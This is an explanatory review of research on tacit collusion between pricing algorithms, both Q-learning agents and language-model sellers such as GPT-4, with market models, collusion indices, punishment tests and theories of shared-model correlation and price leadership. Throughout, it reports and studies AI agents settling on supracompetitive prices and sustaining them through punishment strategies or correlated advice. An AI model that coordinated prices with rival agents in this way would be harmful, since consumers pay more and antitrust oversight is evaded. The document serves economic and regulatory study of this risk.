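# How the choice of partners shaped findings on collusion between pricing algorithms and language-model agents

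## How collusion between pricing agents is measured, and what a pairing is

Algorithmic collusion occurs when competing pricing programs settle on prices above the competitive level without being programmed to. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, class it as tacit collusion, which is coordination that firms sustain without an explicit agreement. This troubles regulators because antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which every seller runs the same algorithm, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

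Real sellers do not choose their rivals' software, so it matters how an agent that colludes with its own copy would behave with other agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, apply a distinction from laboratory economics to this problem. Apparent collusion may be an individual strategy that the agent would use in any market, or a convention that works only within one pair. Testing the agent only with its usual partner cannot show which it is.

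### The repeated pricing market

Much of this research uses the market that Calvano and colleagues set up, or a close variant. It is a form of Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices and buyers then decide how much each firm sells. In each round, the sellers set their prices simultaneously. Buyers then choose among the products or buy nothing. Each seller's profit is its price minus its unit cost, multiplied by the quantity it sold. Everyone then sees the prices, and the next round begins with the same products and costs.

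A logit formula determines how buyers divide. Seller $i$ sells the quantity

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the seller's price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product, $n$ is the number of sellers, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying from none of them. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When $\mu$ is close to zero, the products are near-perfect substitutes and the cheapest seller takes almost the whole market. A larger $\mu$ lets a seller charge a little more than its rival and still keep many customers.

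Two prices serve as landmarks. The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both for two identical sellers with unit cost $c$. Write $s(p)$ for the share of buyers that each seller gets when both charge $p$. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on every unit it still sells, and loses some buyers to the rival or to the outside option. Gain and loss balance at

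$$p^N = c + \frac{\mu}{1-s(p^N)}$$

A monopolist who owned both products would not mind buyers moving from one to the other. Only the buyers who leave the market altogether count as a loss, and the condition becomes

$$p^M = c + \frac{\mu}{1-2s(p^M)}$$

The price appears on both sides of each equation, so it has to be found numerically. With the usual two-seller parameters (quality 2, cost 1, $\mu$ = 0.25, $a_0$ = 0), the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The table also includes a case between the two.

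| Both sellers charge | Share of buyers per seller | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.47 | 6% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1.69 | 0.44 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.36 | 27% | 0.34 | 1 |

The monopoly price is good for both sellers but unstable in any single round. If one seller cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the first seller's profit for that round rises to about 0.41 and the other's falls to about 0.20, which is less than it would earn under competition.

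### The collusion index

The last column of the table comes from a formula that Calvano and colleagues use to put every market on one scale:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller once behaviour has settled, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive price, and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. If $\pi^N$ is 0.22 and $\pi^M$ is 0.34, an average profit of 0.30 gives (0.30 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22), or about 0.67. This means the sellers captured about two thirds of the extra profit they would have made by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one.

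Garra computes the index from prices instead of profits, as do Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, and the two versions give different results. The middle row of the table scores 0.67 on profit but 0.47 on price, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measure, the percentage by which prices exceed the competitive price. On that measure, full collusion in the two-seller market above would be about 31%.

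Small positive scores can be artefacts of the price grid. Calvano and colleagues let their agents choose among only 15 prices, and the exact competitive price may not be one of them. If the agents settle on the nearest available price above it, the index is about 0.12. Very high prices can lower the score, because profit falls once prices pass the monopoly level. A market with prices far above that level can therefore look competitive.

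The competitive and monopoly prices also vary by market. In Lee's version with four sellers, they are 1.33 and 2.05, so a price of 1.69 indicates a different degree of collusion there. The index describes a market with particular sellers in it, not an individual agent. Because the formula averages over sellers, it also doesn't show how much each one earned, which matters little when the sellers are copies of one another but a good deal when they are not.

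### How the two main kinds of agent set prices

A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error, and it stores what it has learned in a table. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues each row is a situation, namely the pair of prices from the previous round, and each column is a price the agent could charge now. Fifteen possible prices make 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Every cell holds an estimate of what that price is worth in that situation, counting future profit as well as present profit. After each round the agent revises one cell, the one it has just used, by a rule that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, write out in full. In slightly simplified notation:

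$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

In this rule, $s$ is the situation (no longer a market share), $a$ is the price the agent charged, $\pi$ is the profit it earned and $s'$ is the situation that followed. The learning rate $\alpha$, usually 0.15, sets how far one round can shift the estimate. The discount factor $\delta$, usually 0.95, sets how much the next round's profit counts today. Suppose a cell's value is 5, the round brings a profit of 0.30, and the best cell in the new situation has a value of 6. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. In round $t$ the agent picks a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, so that it learns about prices it would otherwise neglect. At the common setting of $\beta$ = 0.000004, two thirds of its choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about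 2% after a million. Training ends when neither agent's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 rounds. The rule has no term for the rival, which affects the table only through the profit and the next situation. The finished table therefore reflects play against one particular opponent, much of it while that opponent was experimenting too.

A language-model seller, by contrast, is already trained and does not change during the experiment. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed the loop that later studies copy. Each round is a separate call to the model, which keeps no memory between calls, so the program running the experiment puts the history in the prompt. The prompt contains the goal (maximise long-run profit), the unit cost, a warning against very high prices, a record of up to 100 past rounds, and the model's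 own notes from the previous round. The record lists every seller's prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes labelled as plans and insights, and a price. The program passes the price to the market, adds the outcome to the record, and repeats the process for 300 rounds. Lee's version uses a record of 20 rounds and allows at most 40 words each for the plan and the insight. The model does not see the demand formula in either version. Fish and colleagues also do not tell the model that its competitor is a computer or uses the same technology, so any effect of pairing a model with itself has to work through the prices.

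### Collusion and other causes of high prices

A high index shows that profits are high, but whether the sellers are colluding depends on why profits are high. Calvano and colleagues insist on the economists' strict definition, in which collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. In the two-seller market above, undercutting the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by about 0.07 for one round. If the rival responds by returning to the competitive price for good, the undercutter loses about 0.11 in every later round, so a seller that values future profit enough will not undercut. Fish and colleagues use a looser definition, under which any supracompetitive outcome counts if learning algorithms produced it without human design. "Supracompetitive" is the neutral term for any price above the competitive level, whatever the cause.

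High prices can have many other causes. Calvano and colleagues mention revenue-management programs that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. Such a program underestimates how much buyers care about price, so it overcharges by mistake. They also cite an early experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning agents chose how much to produce. Agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did, although an agent without memory cannot punish a rival. An agent may also stop exploring before it has tried a price cut that would have raised its profit. And agents that learn side by side can make correlated errors, so that both overestimate the profit from the same high price, a mechanism that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit to Banchio and Mantegazza. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, divides the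 possibilities into algorithms that have learned tit-for-tat (answering a rival's move in kind) and algorithms that have made statistical mistakes.

The usual way to tell these apart is to force one trained agent to cut its price for a single round and see how its rival responds. Calvano and colleagues found that the rival's price dropped and then both prices climbed back, and they interpreted the drop as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern, then forced a price rise instead. The rival's price also dropped after the rise, in 960 of 1,024 pairs. They concede that a strict enforcement rule could respond to any departure from the usual price, including a rise. But it would be odd for a rival enforcing high prices to react to a rise much as it reacts to a cut, so the drop alone does not show that the rival is punishing the other agent.

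The effect of changing an agent's partner depends on why prices were high. A program that overcharges because it ignores its rivals should overcharge against any partner. High prices sustained by punishment require a partner that detects the punishment and responds to it. High prices caused by correlated errors should fade with a new partner, even though no punishment sustained them, because the errors arose from the original agents' interaction.

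### What makes two partners alike

Self-play means training or testing an agent against a copy of itself. Cross-play means testing it with a partner it did not train with, or with a different kind of agent. The copies in self-play can still differ. Two Q-learning agents share their code but fill in separate tables, and in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, only a little over a quarter of the sessions ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. Two language-model sellers in a self-play market are the same model, but they have different notes and sales, and the model picks its words partly at random.

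Suppose agents A1 and A2 train together, and B1 and B2 train together under the same settings but with different random draws. The standard experiment measures $\Delta$(A1, A2). The cross-play figure is $\Delta$(A1, B2), measured after training has stopped. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that the cross-play figure is closer to what a firm would face, because a firm trains its software before release and then competes against software it has never encountered. A gap between the two figures is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the agent has adapted to one partner's behavior rather than to the market in general.

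This kind of stranger is still very similar to the old partner. Two sellers can be alike in at least seven ways, and the two standard experiments combine most of them.

| Likeness | Q-learning pair (Calvano and colleagues) | Language-model pair (Fish and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Same code | Yes, one update rule | Yes, one loop of prompt, notes and price |
| Same settings | Yes: learning rate, exploration, starting values | Yes, including the length of the record |
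| Joint training | Yes, in one long run | None in the market, though the pair builds up a shared price history |
| Same underlying model | Does not apply | Yes, GPT-4 |
| Same prompt | Does not apply | Yes |
| Same data | Yes, both see the last round's prices | Yes, both see up to 100 rounds of prices |
| Same objective | Yes, discounted profit | Yes, long-run profit in plain words |

"Same-model" therefore means different things in the two literatures. For Q-learning agents, it means that they share code, settings, data and an objective, and are trained together. Language-model sellers have a shared underlying model and prompt in place of joint training. When a market of such sellers produces high prices, any of these shared features could be responsible, and the experiment alone cannot show which.

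Other designs remove one likeness and keep the rest. Eschenbaum and colleagues remove joint training by matching agents from separate runs. Lee changes the underlying model and holds the prompt, the record and the objective fixed. Keppo and colleagues start from two identical patient sellers and vary the objective, data access, model size or algorithm type. By contrast, the asymmetry tests of Calvano and colleagues changed the firms but kept every likeness in the table. They gave the sellers unequal costs or unequal demand, had both run the same algorithm, and still found substantial collusion.

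## Theory: why a rival's algorithm should matter

When sellers keep prices high together, each one's best price depends on whether its rivals value future profit, whether they notice a price cut, and how they respond to it. The rivals' software determines all three, so changing it can change the outcome. Some models predict that sellers that differ will collude less, while others predict that they will charge more than identical sellers.

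### The threat of a price war

The standard explanation of tacit collusion is the threat of a permanent return to the competitive price, a rule economists call a grim trigger. The threat works only if sellers are patient enough, which can be written as a condition on the discount factor $\delta$.

Let $\pi^C$ be a seller's profit per round while everyone holds the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the round when it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ its profit under competition. Holding the price forever is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting brings $\pi^D$ now and $\pi^N$ in every later round, which is worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Holding is at least as good if

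$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

The top of the fraction is the one-round gain from undercutting. The bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later round.

In Lee's market with four sellers, each earns 0.20 at the monopoly price and 0.08 under competition. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54, to keep to the monopoly price. A cut to 1.60 earns slightly more, which raises the minimum to about 0.56. In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, the gain from cutting the price is smaller relative to the loss from the competition that follows, so a discount factor of about 0.39 is enough.

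Every seller has to meet the condition, so whether collusion holds depends on the least patient one. Suppose three of the four sellers have a discount factor of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.30. For a patient seller, holding the monopoly price is worth 4.00 and undercutting is worth 1.86. For the impatient seller, holding is worth 0.29 and undercutting 0.37, so it undercuts. Collusion fails even though the average discount factor, 0.79, is far above the threshold.

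One impatient seller does not necessarily push prices down to the competitive level. At a common price of 1.60, undercutting is less tempting and the threshold falls to about 0.26, so all four sellers would hold that price. Each would earn about 0.14, which includes roughly half of the extra profit that full collusion would bring.

The formula also assumes that rivals notice the cut and punish it forever. A shorter punishment costs the undercutter less. With Lee's figures, the undercutter gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in each round of punishment, so a single round would not deter even a perfectly patient seller. Two rounds would deter it only if the seller's discount factor is at least 0.69. Against a rival that ignores past prices, undercutting carries no penalty, so patience does not help. The condition therefore depends on both the patience of a seller's own program and the punishment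 by its rivals' programs.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues use this logic to model mismatched sellers. Two firms with equal costs compete indefinitely, and each can choose only between a target price and the competitive price. Each firm's sales fall linearly with its own price and rise linearly with its rival's. Both firms follow the grim trigger.

Their first result is the patience condition, which each seller must meet separately. The patience required rises with the target price, so a pair with one impatient seller can sustain fewer high prices than a pair with two patient ones. Real thresholds would be somewhat higher than the model's, because a real seller could choose the most profitable price cut instead of dropping straight to the competitive price.

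Their second result concerns access to data. Suppose seller 2 notices a price cut by seller 1 only with probability $m_2$. A cut that goes unnoticed brings extra profit and no price war, so seller 1 now needs

$$\delta_1 \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{(\pi^D-\pi^C)+m_2(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, seller 1 needs a discount factor of at least 0.39 to keep colluding if seller 2 notices every price cut. The minimum rises to 0.56 if seller 2 notices half the cuts, and to 0.86 if it notices one in ten. Poor data at one seller therefore makes undercutting more tempting for the other, even if the other has perfect data. The model leaves out false alarms, which could start price wars when no one has cut prices.

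In Keppo and colleagues' formulas, the seller who is less patient or has poorer data undermines collusion, although they attribute both results to the differences between sellers. Under their model, a mismatched pair should do as badly as two equally impatient sellers, or two with equally poor data. Their experiments only partly fit this prediction, because the pair with unequal patience charged less than two patient sellers but more than two impatient ones.

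### Two sellers, one language model

High prices do not always need a threat behind them. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, model two sellers that ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and then follow its advice. A parameter $r$, between 1 and 2, sets how profitable the high price is. With $r$ = 1.5, the value in their examples, a seller's profit is:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
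|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges the low price | 3.5 | 2 |

The low price earns 0.5 more whatever the rival does. Two sellers that chose independently should therefore both end up charging it.

Cao and Hu describe the language model with two numbers. Its propensity $\theta$ is the probability that it favours the high price in a given round. Its output fidelity $\rho$ is the probability that a seller's advice matches the price the model favours. In each round the model favours the same price for both sellers, but mismatches occur independently for each seller. If a seller sometimes overrides the advice, the effect is the same as lower fidelity.

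When $\theta$ = 0.5 and $\rho$ = 0.85, a seller that receives high-price advice has a 74.5% chance of facing a rival that received the same advice. Its expected profit is 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5, or about 2.62. A seller that receives low-price advice usually faces a low-price rival, and its expected profit is 0.255 × 3.5 + 0.745 × 2, or about 2.38. High-price advice is therefore associated with higher profits, even though a seller that receives it could earn 0.5 more in that round by ignoring it.

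Retraining can turn this correlation into a lasting rise in prices. After each batch of rounds, the provider compares the profits that followed high-price and low-price advice. It pools both sellers' records and corrects for how often the model gave each kind of advice. $\theta$ rises if the high price did better and falls otherwise. The comparison attributes to the high price a benefit that came from the rival charging the high price too.

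The long-run outcome depends on whether fidelity exceeds the threshold

$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

which is about 0.789 for $r$ = 1.5. Below it, mismatched advice is so common that the low price does better on average, and $\theta$ falls to zero from any starting point. Above it, there are two stable outcomes. At $\rho$ = 0.85, a model that starts with $\theta$ below 0.154 ends up always favouring the low price, while one that starts higher settles at 0.846. Both sellers then charge the high price in about 61% of rounds, and their average profit corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.74. With perfect fidelity, $\theta$ climbs to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1. Firms that want consistent answers raise fidelity without intending to collude, because they turn down the randomness of the model's output.

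These results assume that each batch is large enough for chance to average out. Cao and Hu also simulated smaller batches, with 20 runs for each size, starting from $\theta$ = 0.5. With retraining after every round, 3 of the 20 runs ended at the high-price outcome, compared with 14 with retraining every four rounds and all 20 with retraining every 64. Major providers release new models only every 6 to 12 months, which corresponds to very large batches in Cao and Hu's model.

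Only the correlation requires a shared model. If the sellers used separate models that leaned high or low independently, a seller could infer nothing about its rival's price from the advice it received. The low price would do better by 0.5 on average, and retraining would push both models towards it. Pooling the data matters less, because either seller's records alone would show the same average gap between high and low prices. The second set mainly reduces noise.

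Sellers who share a model may still not receive correlated advice. Cao and Hu assume that the model has a single leaning in each round, which governs its advice to both sellers, and that the sellers send no price history with their questions. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, the sellers call the model separately, and differences in their notes and sales could make it lean differently in each call. Those experiments also cannot test the feedback loop, because they do not retrain the model.

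Conversely, some correlation could survive a change of provider. Cao and Hu point out that companies train smaller models to imitate leading ones, and that different providers train on largely overlapping text. Still, a June 2026 revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) lists diversifying AI providers among the changes that push a market towards competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* models firms that predict what individual customers will pay, and finds that consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more correlated.

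### How differences can raise prices

Some ways of keeping prices high need sellers to behave differently from one another. In price leadership, for example, some firms set a high price and others go along with it. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) model an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and choose the price. The remaining firms, called the fringe, accept that price and produce as much as is profitable. The cartel has to restrict its output to keep the price up. All firms earn more than under competition, but the fringe firms earn the most because they sell more at the same price.

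When there are few firms, a cartel member can lose by leaving for the fringe, even though firms there earn more, because its departure lowers the price noticeably. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, total demand is $n(1-p)$ for $n$ firms, and a firm that makes $q$ units has costs of $q^2/2$. With four firms, competition leads to a price of 0.50 and a profit of 0.125 each. If three of them form a cartel, the price rises to 0.58, each member earns 0.145, and the outsider earns 0.169. No firm then has a reason to switch, since a member that left would earn only 0.142 and the outsider would earn 0.167 if it joined.

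The cartel members in this model have an agreement, which pricing agents lack. But a program that tends to hold a high price could act as the leader without one, as long as its rivals' programs tend to follow.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's *Collusive Price Leadership* (1990), one firm announces a price change and its rival matches it, which makes collusion easier when the firms have unequal information. The leader earns more than the follower, yet a much less informed firm still prefers to follow. Lee cites both this model and the 1983 model for the idea that leading is costly, a pattern that also appeared among Lee's language models, but only the 1983 model predicts it. Unequal information need not harm collusion in Rotemberg and Saloner's model because the follower can see the leader's price and match it, whereas the poorly informed seller in Keppo and colleagues' model may miss a price cut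 altogether.

Price leadership can also weaken the rule that the least patient seller determines whether collusion can be sustained. In the model in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024), collusion is easier to sustain when some firms publish their prices before others. The least patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones, so they receive their profits early.

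Identical agents may have trouble dividing such roles. *The Symmetry Trap* examines games in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. It proves that agents with identical starting points converge on the same random mixture of moves and never split the roles. Pricing has some of this structure if every seller would prefer that another lead.

When some firms can change prices more often than others, prices can rise without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model this difference, which they also observed among online retailers. Firms in the model can use algorithms that respond automatically to rivals' prices. A slow firm has little reason to cut its price if a faster rival will undercut it. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) extends the argument to firms that differ in their ability to commit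 to a pricing rule. If only one firm has software that reliably reacts to rivals, the others expect that firm to undercut them, so they too have less reason to compete on price.

The two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose one seller sets its price for a week and the other can respond within minutes. The slow seller does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast one responds with about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.24 and the fast one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each if they set prices simultaneously. The collusion index would be about 0.38, although neither seller punishes the other or puts any weight on future weeks.

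Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that a single firm with fast pricing and a partly binding rule can raise prices substantially, even if its rival cares only about short-run profit. Such a rival would fail the patience condition, so the two firms could not collude, but prices could still be high. The faster firm can earn more than its share of the profit from collusion, and consumers can end up worse off than under collusion.

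### Predictions that experiments can separate

The theories differ most clearly on how prices in a mixed market compare with prices in the two matched markets, where all sellers are of the same kind.

| Explanation of high prices | Price in the mixed market | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a price war, with unequal patience or data | Equal to the lower of the two matched markets | Neither, while both hold the price |
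| Shared language model | Below both, at the competitive level | Neither |
| Price leadership (d'Aspremont and colleagues) | Can be above both | Followers |
| Price leadership (Rotemberg and Saloner) | Can be above both | Leader |
| Unequal pricing speed | Above both | Faster seller |

Prices in a mixed market can also fall between those in the two matched markets, as they did for the unequally patient pair of Keppo and colleagues. One possible reason is that a patient seller can act like the slow firm in the speed example. If it keeps its price at 1.64 in every round, a rival that considers only the current round earns the most by charging 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive level but below those that two patient sellers could sustain.

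Replacing one provider's model with another's may change several possible causes of high prices at once. The new model may be less patient, less correlated with its rival, or less inclined to lead, and any of these differences could explain a fall in price. An experimenter can test the threat of punishment separately by keeping the same model and removing past prices and notes from the prompts. Sellers that cannot see past prices cannot punish a cut, but a shared model could still give them correlated advice. In the standard experiment all sellers set their prices at the same time, so testing the effect of speed would require letting one seller change its price while the others' prices stayed fixed.

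## Q-learning simulations in which both sellers run the same algorithm

In the standard experiment, from 2020, Calvano and colleagues let pairs of identical Q-learning agents compete until their behaviour settled. The agents ended up with most of the extra profit a monopolist would make, and economists still disagree about why.

### The founding experiment

Each session began with two untrained agents in the two-seller market, with equal costs and quality. The 15 available prices ran in even steps from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). Each agent started with a table that listed, for each price, the discounted profit it would bring against a rival that priced at random. Both agents reduced their exploration on the same schedule, so they experimented and settled down at the same time.

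Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each. Nearly all sessions converged, but only after about 400,000 to several million rounds. Even if each round lasted only a few minutes, convergence would take several years.

The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations, and 0.85 at the setting studied most closely. At that setting, 64% of sessions ended in constant prices and the rest in repeating cycles. In about half of the sessions, each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's. Agents that fell short of a best response usually lost very little profit, and the average loss was 0.2%.

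Two further tests suggested that the agents had learned something strategic. In the first, agents without memory could not punish a price cut, and the index was barely higher than the coarse price grid alone could produce. In the second, the index dropped to 0.16 when the discount factor fell to 0.35. This is weaker evidence, because the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn. At still lower values the index rose slightly, contrary to theory.

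The main evidence for punishment came from an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues forced a trained agent to cut its price for one round. In sessions where both agents had settled on 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices were usually back at their old level after five to seven rounds. The agent that made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit, and across all sessions such cuts were unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Even a small cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, brought both sellers down to about 1.55. They argued that this further drop indicated punishment, because prices returning mechanically to their old level would not first move further away from it.

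### Checks that changed the firms

Calvano and colleagues then varied the market:

| Change to the market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Moderate random shocks to demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random shocks to demand | 0.70 |
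| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

The checks with unequal costs are the most relevant to the choice of partner. The index was still 75.9% when one seller's costs were half the other's, although economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion because the sellers must settle on a division of the profit as well as a price level. The high-cost seller gained more from collusion, relative to its competitive profit, than the low-cost seller did. Maximum joint profit would have required the high-cost seller to give up sales to its lower-cost rival. Calvano and colleagues think that this alone explains the lower index, and that coordination was no harder for the agents.

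In every row of the table, however, the algorithms were matched and learned together. The online appendix reports a check with unequal learning and exploration rates, but both sellers were still Q-learning agents that trained together. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that coordination might be easier between programs of the same class, and called for tests with programs of different classes.

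Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning agents set prices in turn rather than simultaneously, so each responded to a price its rival had already posted. The agents still shared an algorithm and a training run. When there were few possible prices, they could converge on collusive equilibria. With more possible prices, they increasingly ended in asymmetric cycles, with prices still above the competitive level.

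### Whether the price drop is a punishment

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel challenge the punishment interpretation with an example in which prices drop and recover without any enforcement. Each seller can charge only the competitive (low) price or the monopoly (high) price. Seller 1 charges the high price unless it alone charged the low price in the last round, in which case it charges the low price again. Seller 2 also charges the high price unless seller 1 alone charged the low price in the last round. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, and seller 1 loses money overall. But seller 1 never reacts to a cut by seller 2. Seller 2 could undercut forever and earn 0.37 per round instead of 0.34, so nothing enforces the high price.

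In 89% of the 1,024 pairs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication, all 225 combinations of last-round prices eventually led to the same final price pair or cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the agents restart cooperation after any disturbance. But if every starting point leads to the same place, prices will return there after any disturbance, whether or not anyone has cheated. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking 14 rounds on average. Training did have an effect, since trained pairs returned in 99% of trials and took 5 rounds on average.

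Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each partner's fixed strategy, which raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were playing a best response in only one pair, compared with about half of the sessions in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the disagreement mainly to the range of deviations each test covers. They also trained the agents differently, for a fixed 2 million rounds with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

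Real punishment strategies do exist in this setting, but one of them restores high prices only if the partner follows a compatible rule. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues identify a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, under which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round, and the low price otherwise. If both sellers follow it, an accidental cut leads to one round of low prices and then a return to high ones. Against a partner that always charged the high price, a seller using this strategy would never recover from its own accidental cut, because the two prices would keep differing. Joint training can produce compatible rules, but a new partner may not have one.

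### Too little exploration

Another explanation for high prices is that imperfect exploration keeps the agents from learning that undercutting is profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued this in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). Bichler and colleagues report that later work by Abada and others found no collusion among Q-learning agents that explored enough.

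The results of Calvano and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their index tended to be highest when the agents explored extensively. The two findings are compatible if the timing of exploration matters. In the 2020 experiment, agents did most of their exploring while the rival was also pricing at random, and had almost stopped exploring by the time prices settled. An agent could therefore try every price many times and still know little about undercutting a rival that had settled on a high price.

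Cutting exploration further does not keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held training at 2 million rounds and increased the number of possible prices, which left fewer trials for each cell of the table. Their price-based index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which according to den Boer and colleagues is also the best price against a rival that chooses at random. The agents may have learned little more than how to price against a randomly exploring rival. By this measure, too little exploration explains moderately high prices but not the much higher ones in the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues still obtained a profit-based index of 0.70 with 100 prices when they trained the agents until behaviour was stable.

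Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the two-price market. About 41% of the pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% learned the grim trigger. Another 3.6% always charged the low price, and the remaining 53% were not in any equilibrium. Both sellers charged the monopoly price in about 75% of rounds, so at least 30 percentage points of this must have come from pairs without a collusive equilibrium. The experiment evidently produced both punishment and failed learning.

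These simulations also show why starting together helps the agents learn to collude. To discover that a shared high price is profitable, both agents usually have to try it in the same round by chance. The probability of this is a quarter of the product of their exploration rates. It is about 2% at round 12,300, when win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, and less than 0.01% by round 40,000. If one agent had started 20,000 rounds before the other, the probability would be about 0.3% when the later agent reached round 12,300. Den Boer and colleagues expect the results to hold under moderate differences in learning and exploration rates, but are less sure that they would hold with different starting times.

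The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further and concludes that so much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". That seems too strong for matching settings, since two firms could buy the same product with the same defaults without any agreement. A simultaneous start is harder to explain this way. Den Boer and colleagues also object to the time scale. With a discount factor of 0.95, more than 99.9% of a seller's discounted profit comes from the first 165 rounds, when the agents price almost entirely at random.

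*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that high prices can persist without any punishment. It studies Q-learning agents that explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. If every value starts at zero and all the sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, that price earns a profit and its value becomes positive, while the values of untried prices stay at zero. The sellers then charge the high price forever, because they never learned what undercutting would earn.

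The proof gives a minimum probability for this outcome, but the path is very unlikely. With 15 prices, two sellers have a 1 in 225 chance of both picking a given price in the first round. The result therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how often it happens. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide which price prevails. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would produce a grim trigger, so their theory allows for both kinds of high price.

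The sellers in this proof can differ. They have separate tables, and the argument requires only that each makes a positive profit at the shared price. In a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues, which Chica and colleagues discuss, both players instead share a single table. Under certain conditions, including optimistic starting values, they learn win-stay, lose-shift.

High prices depend on neither seller having learned what undercutting would earn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested short-sighted agents that updated their profit estimates for every price after each round, not just the price they charged. The agents based each update on the profit that price would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices fell to the competitive level with this method. Two sellers with quite different code could keep prices high if neither ever tested a cut, but one that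 worked out the profit from undercutting could end the arrangement even if its rival had not.

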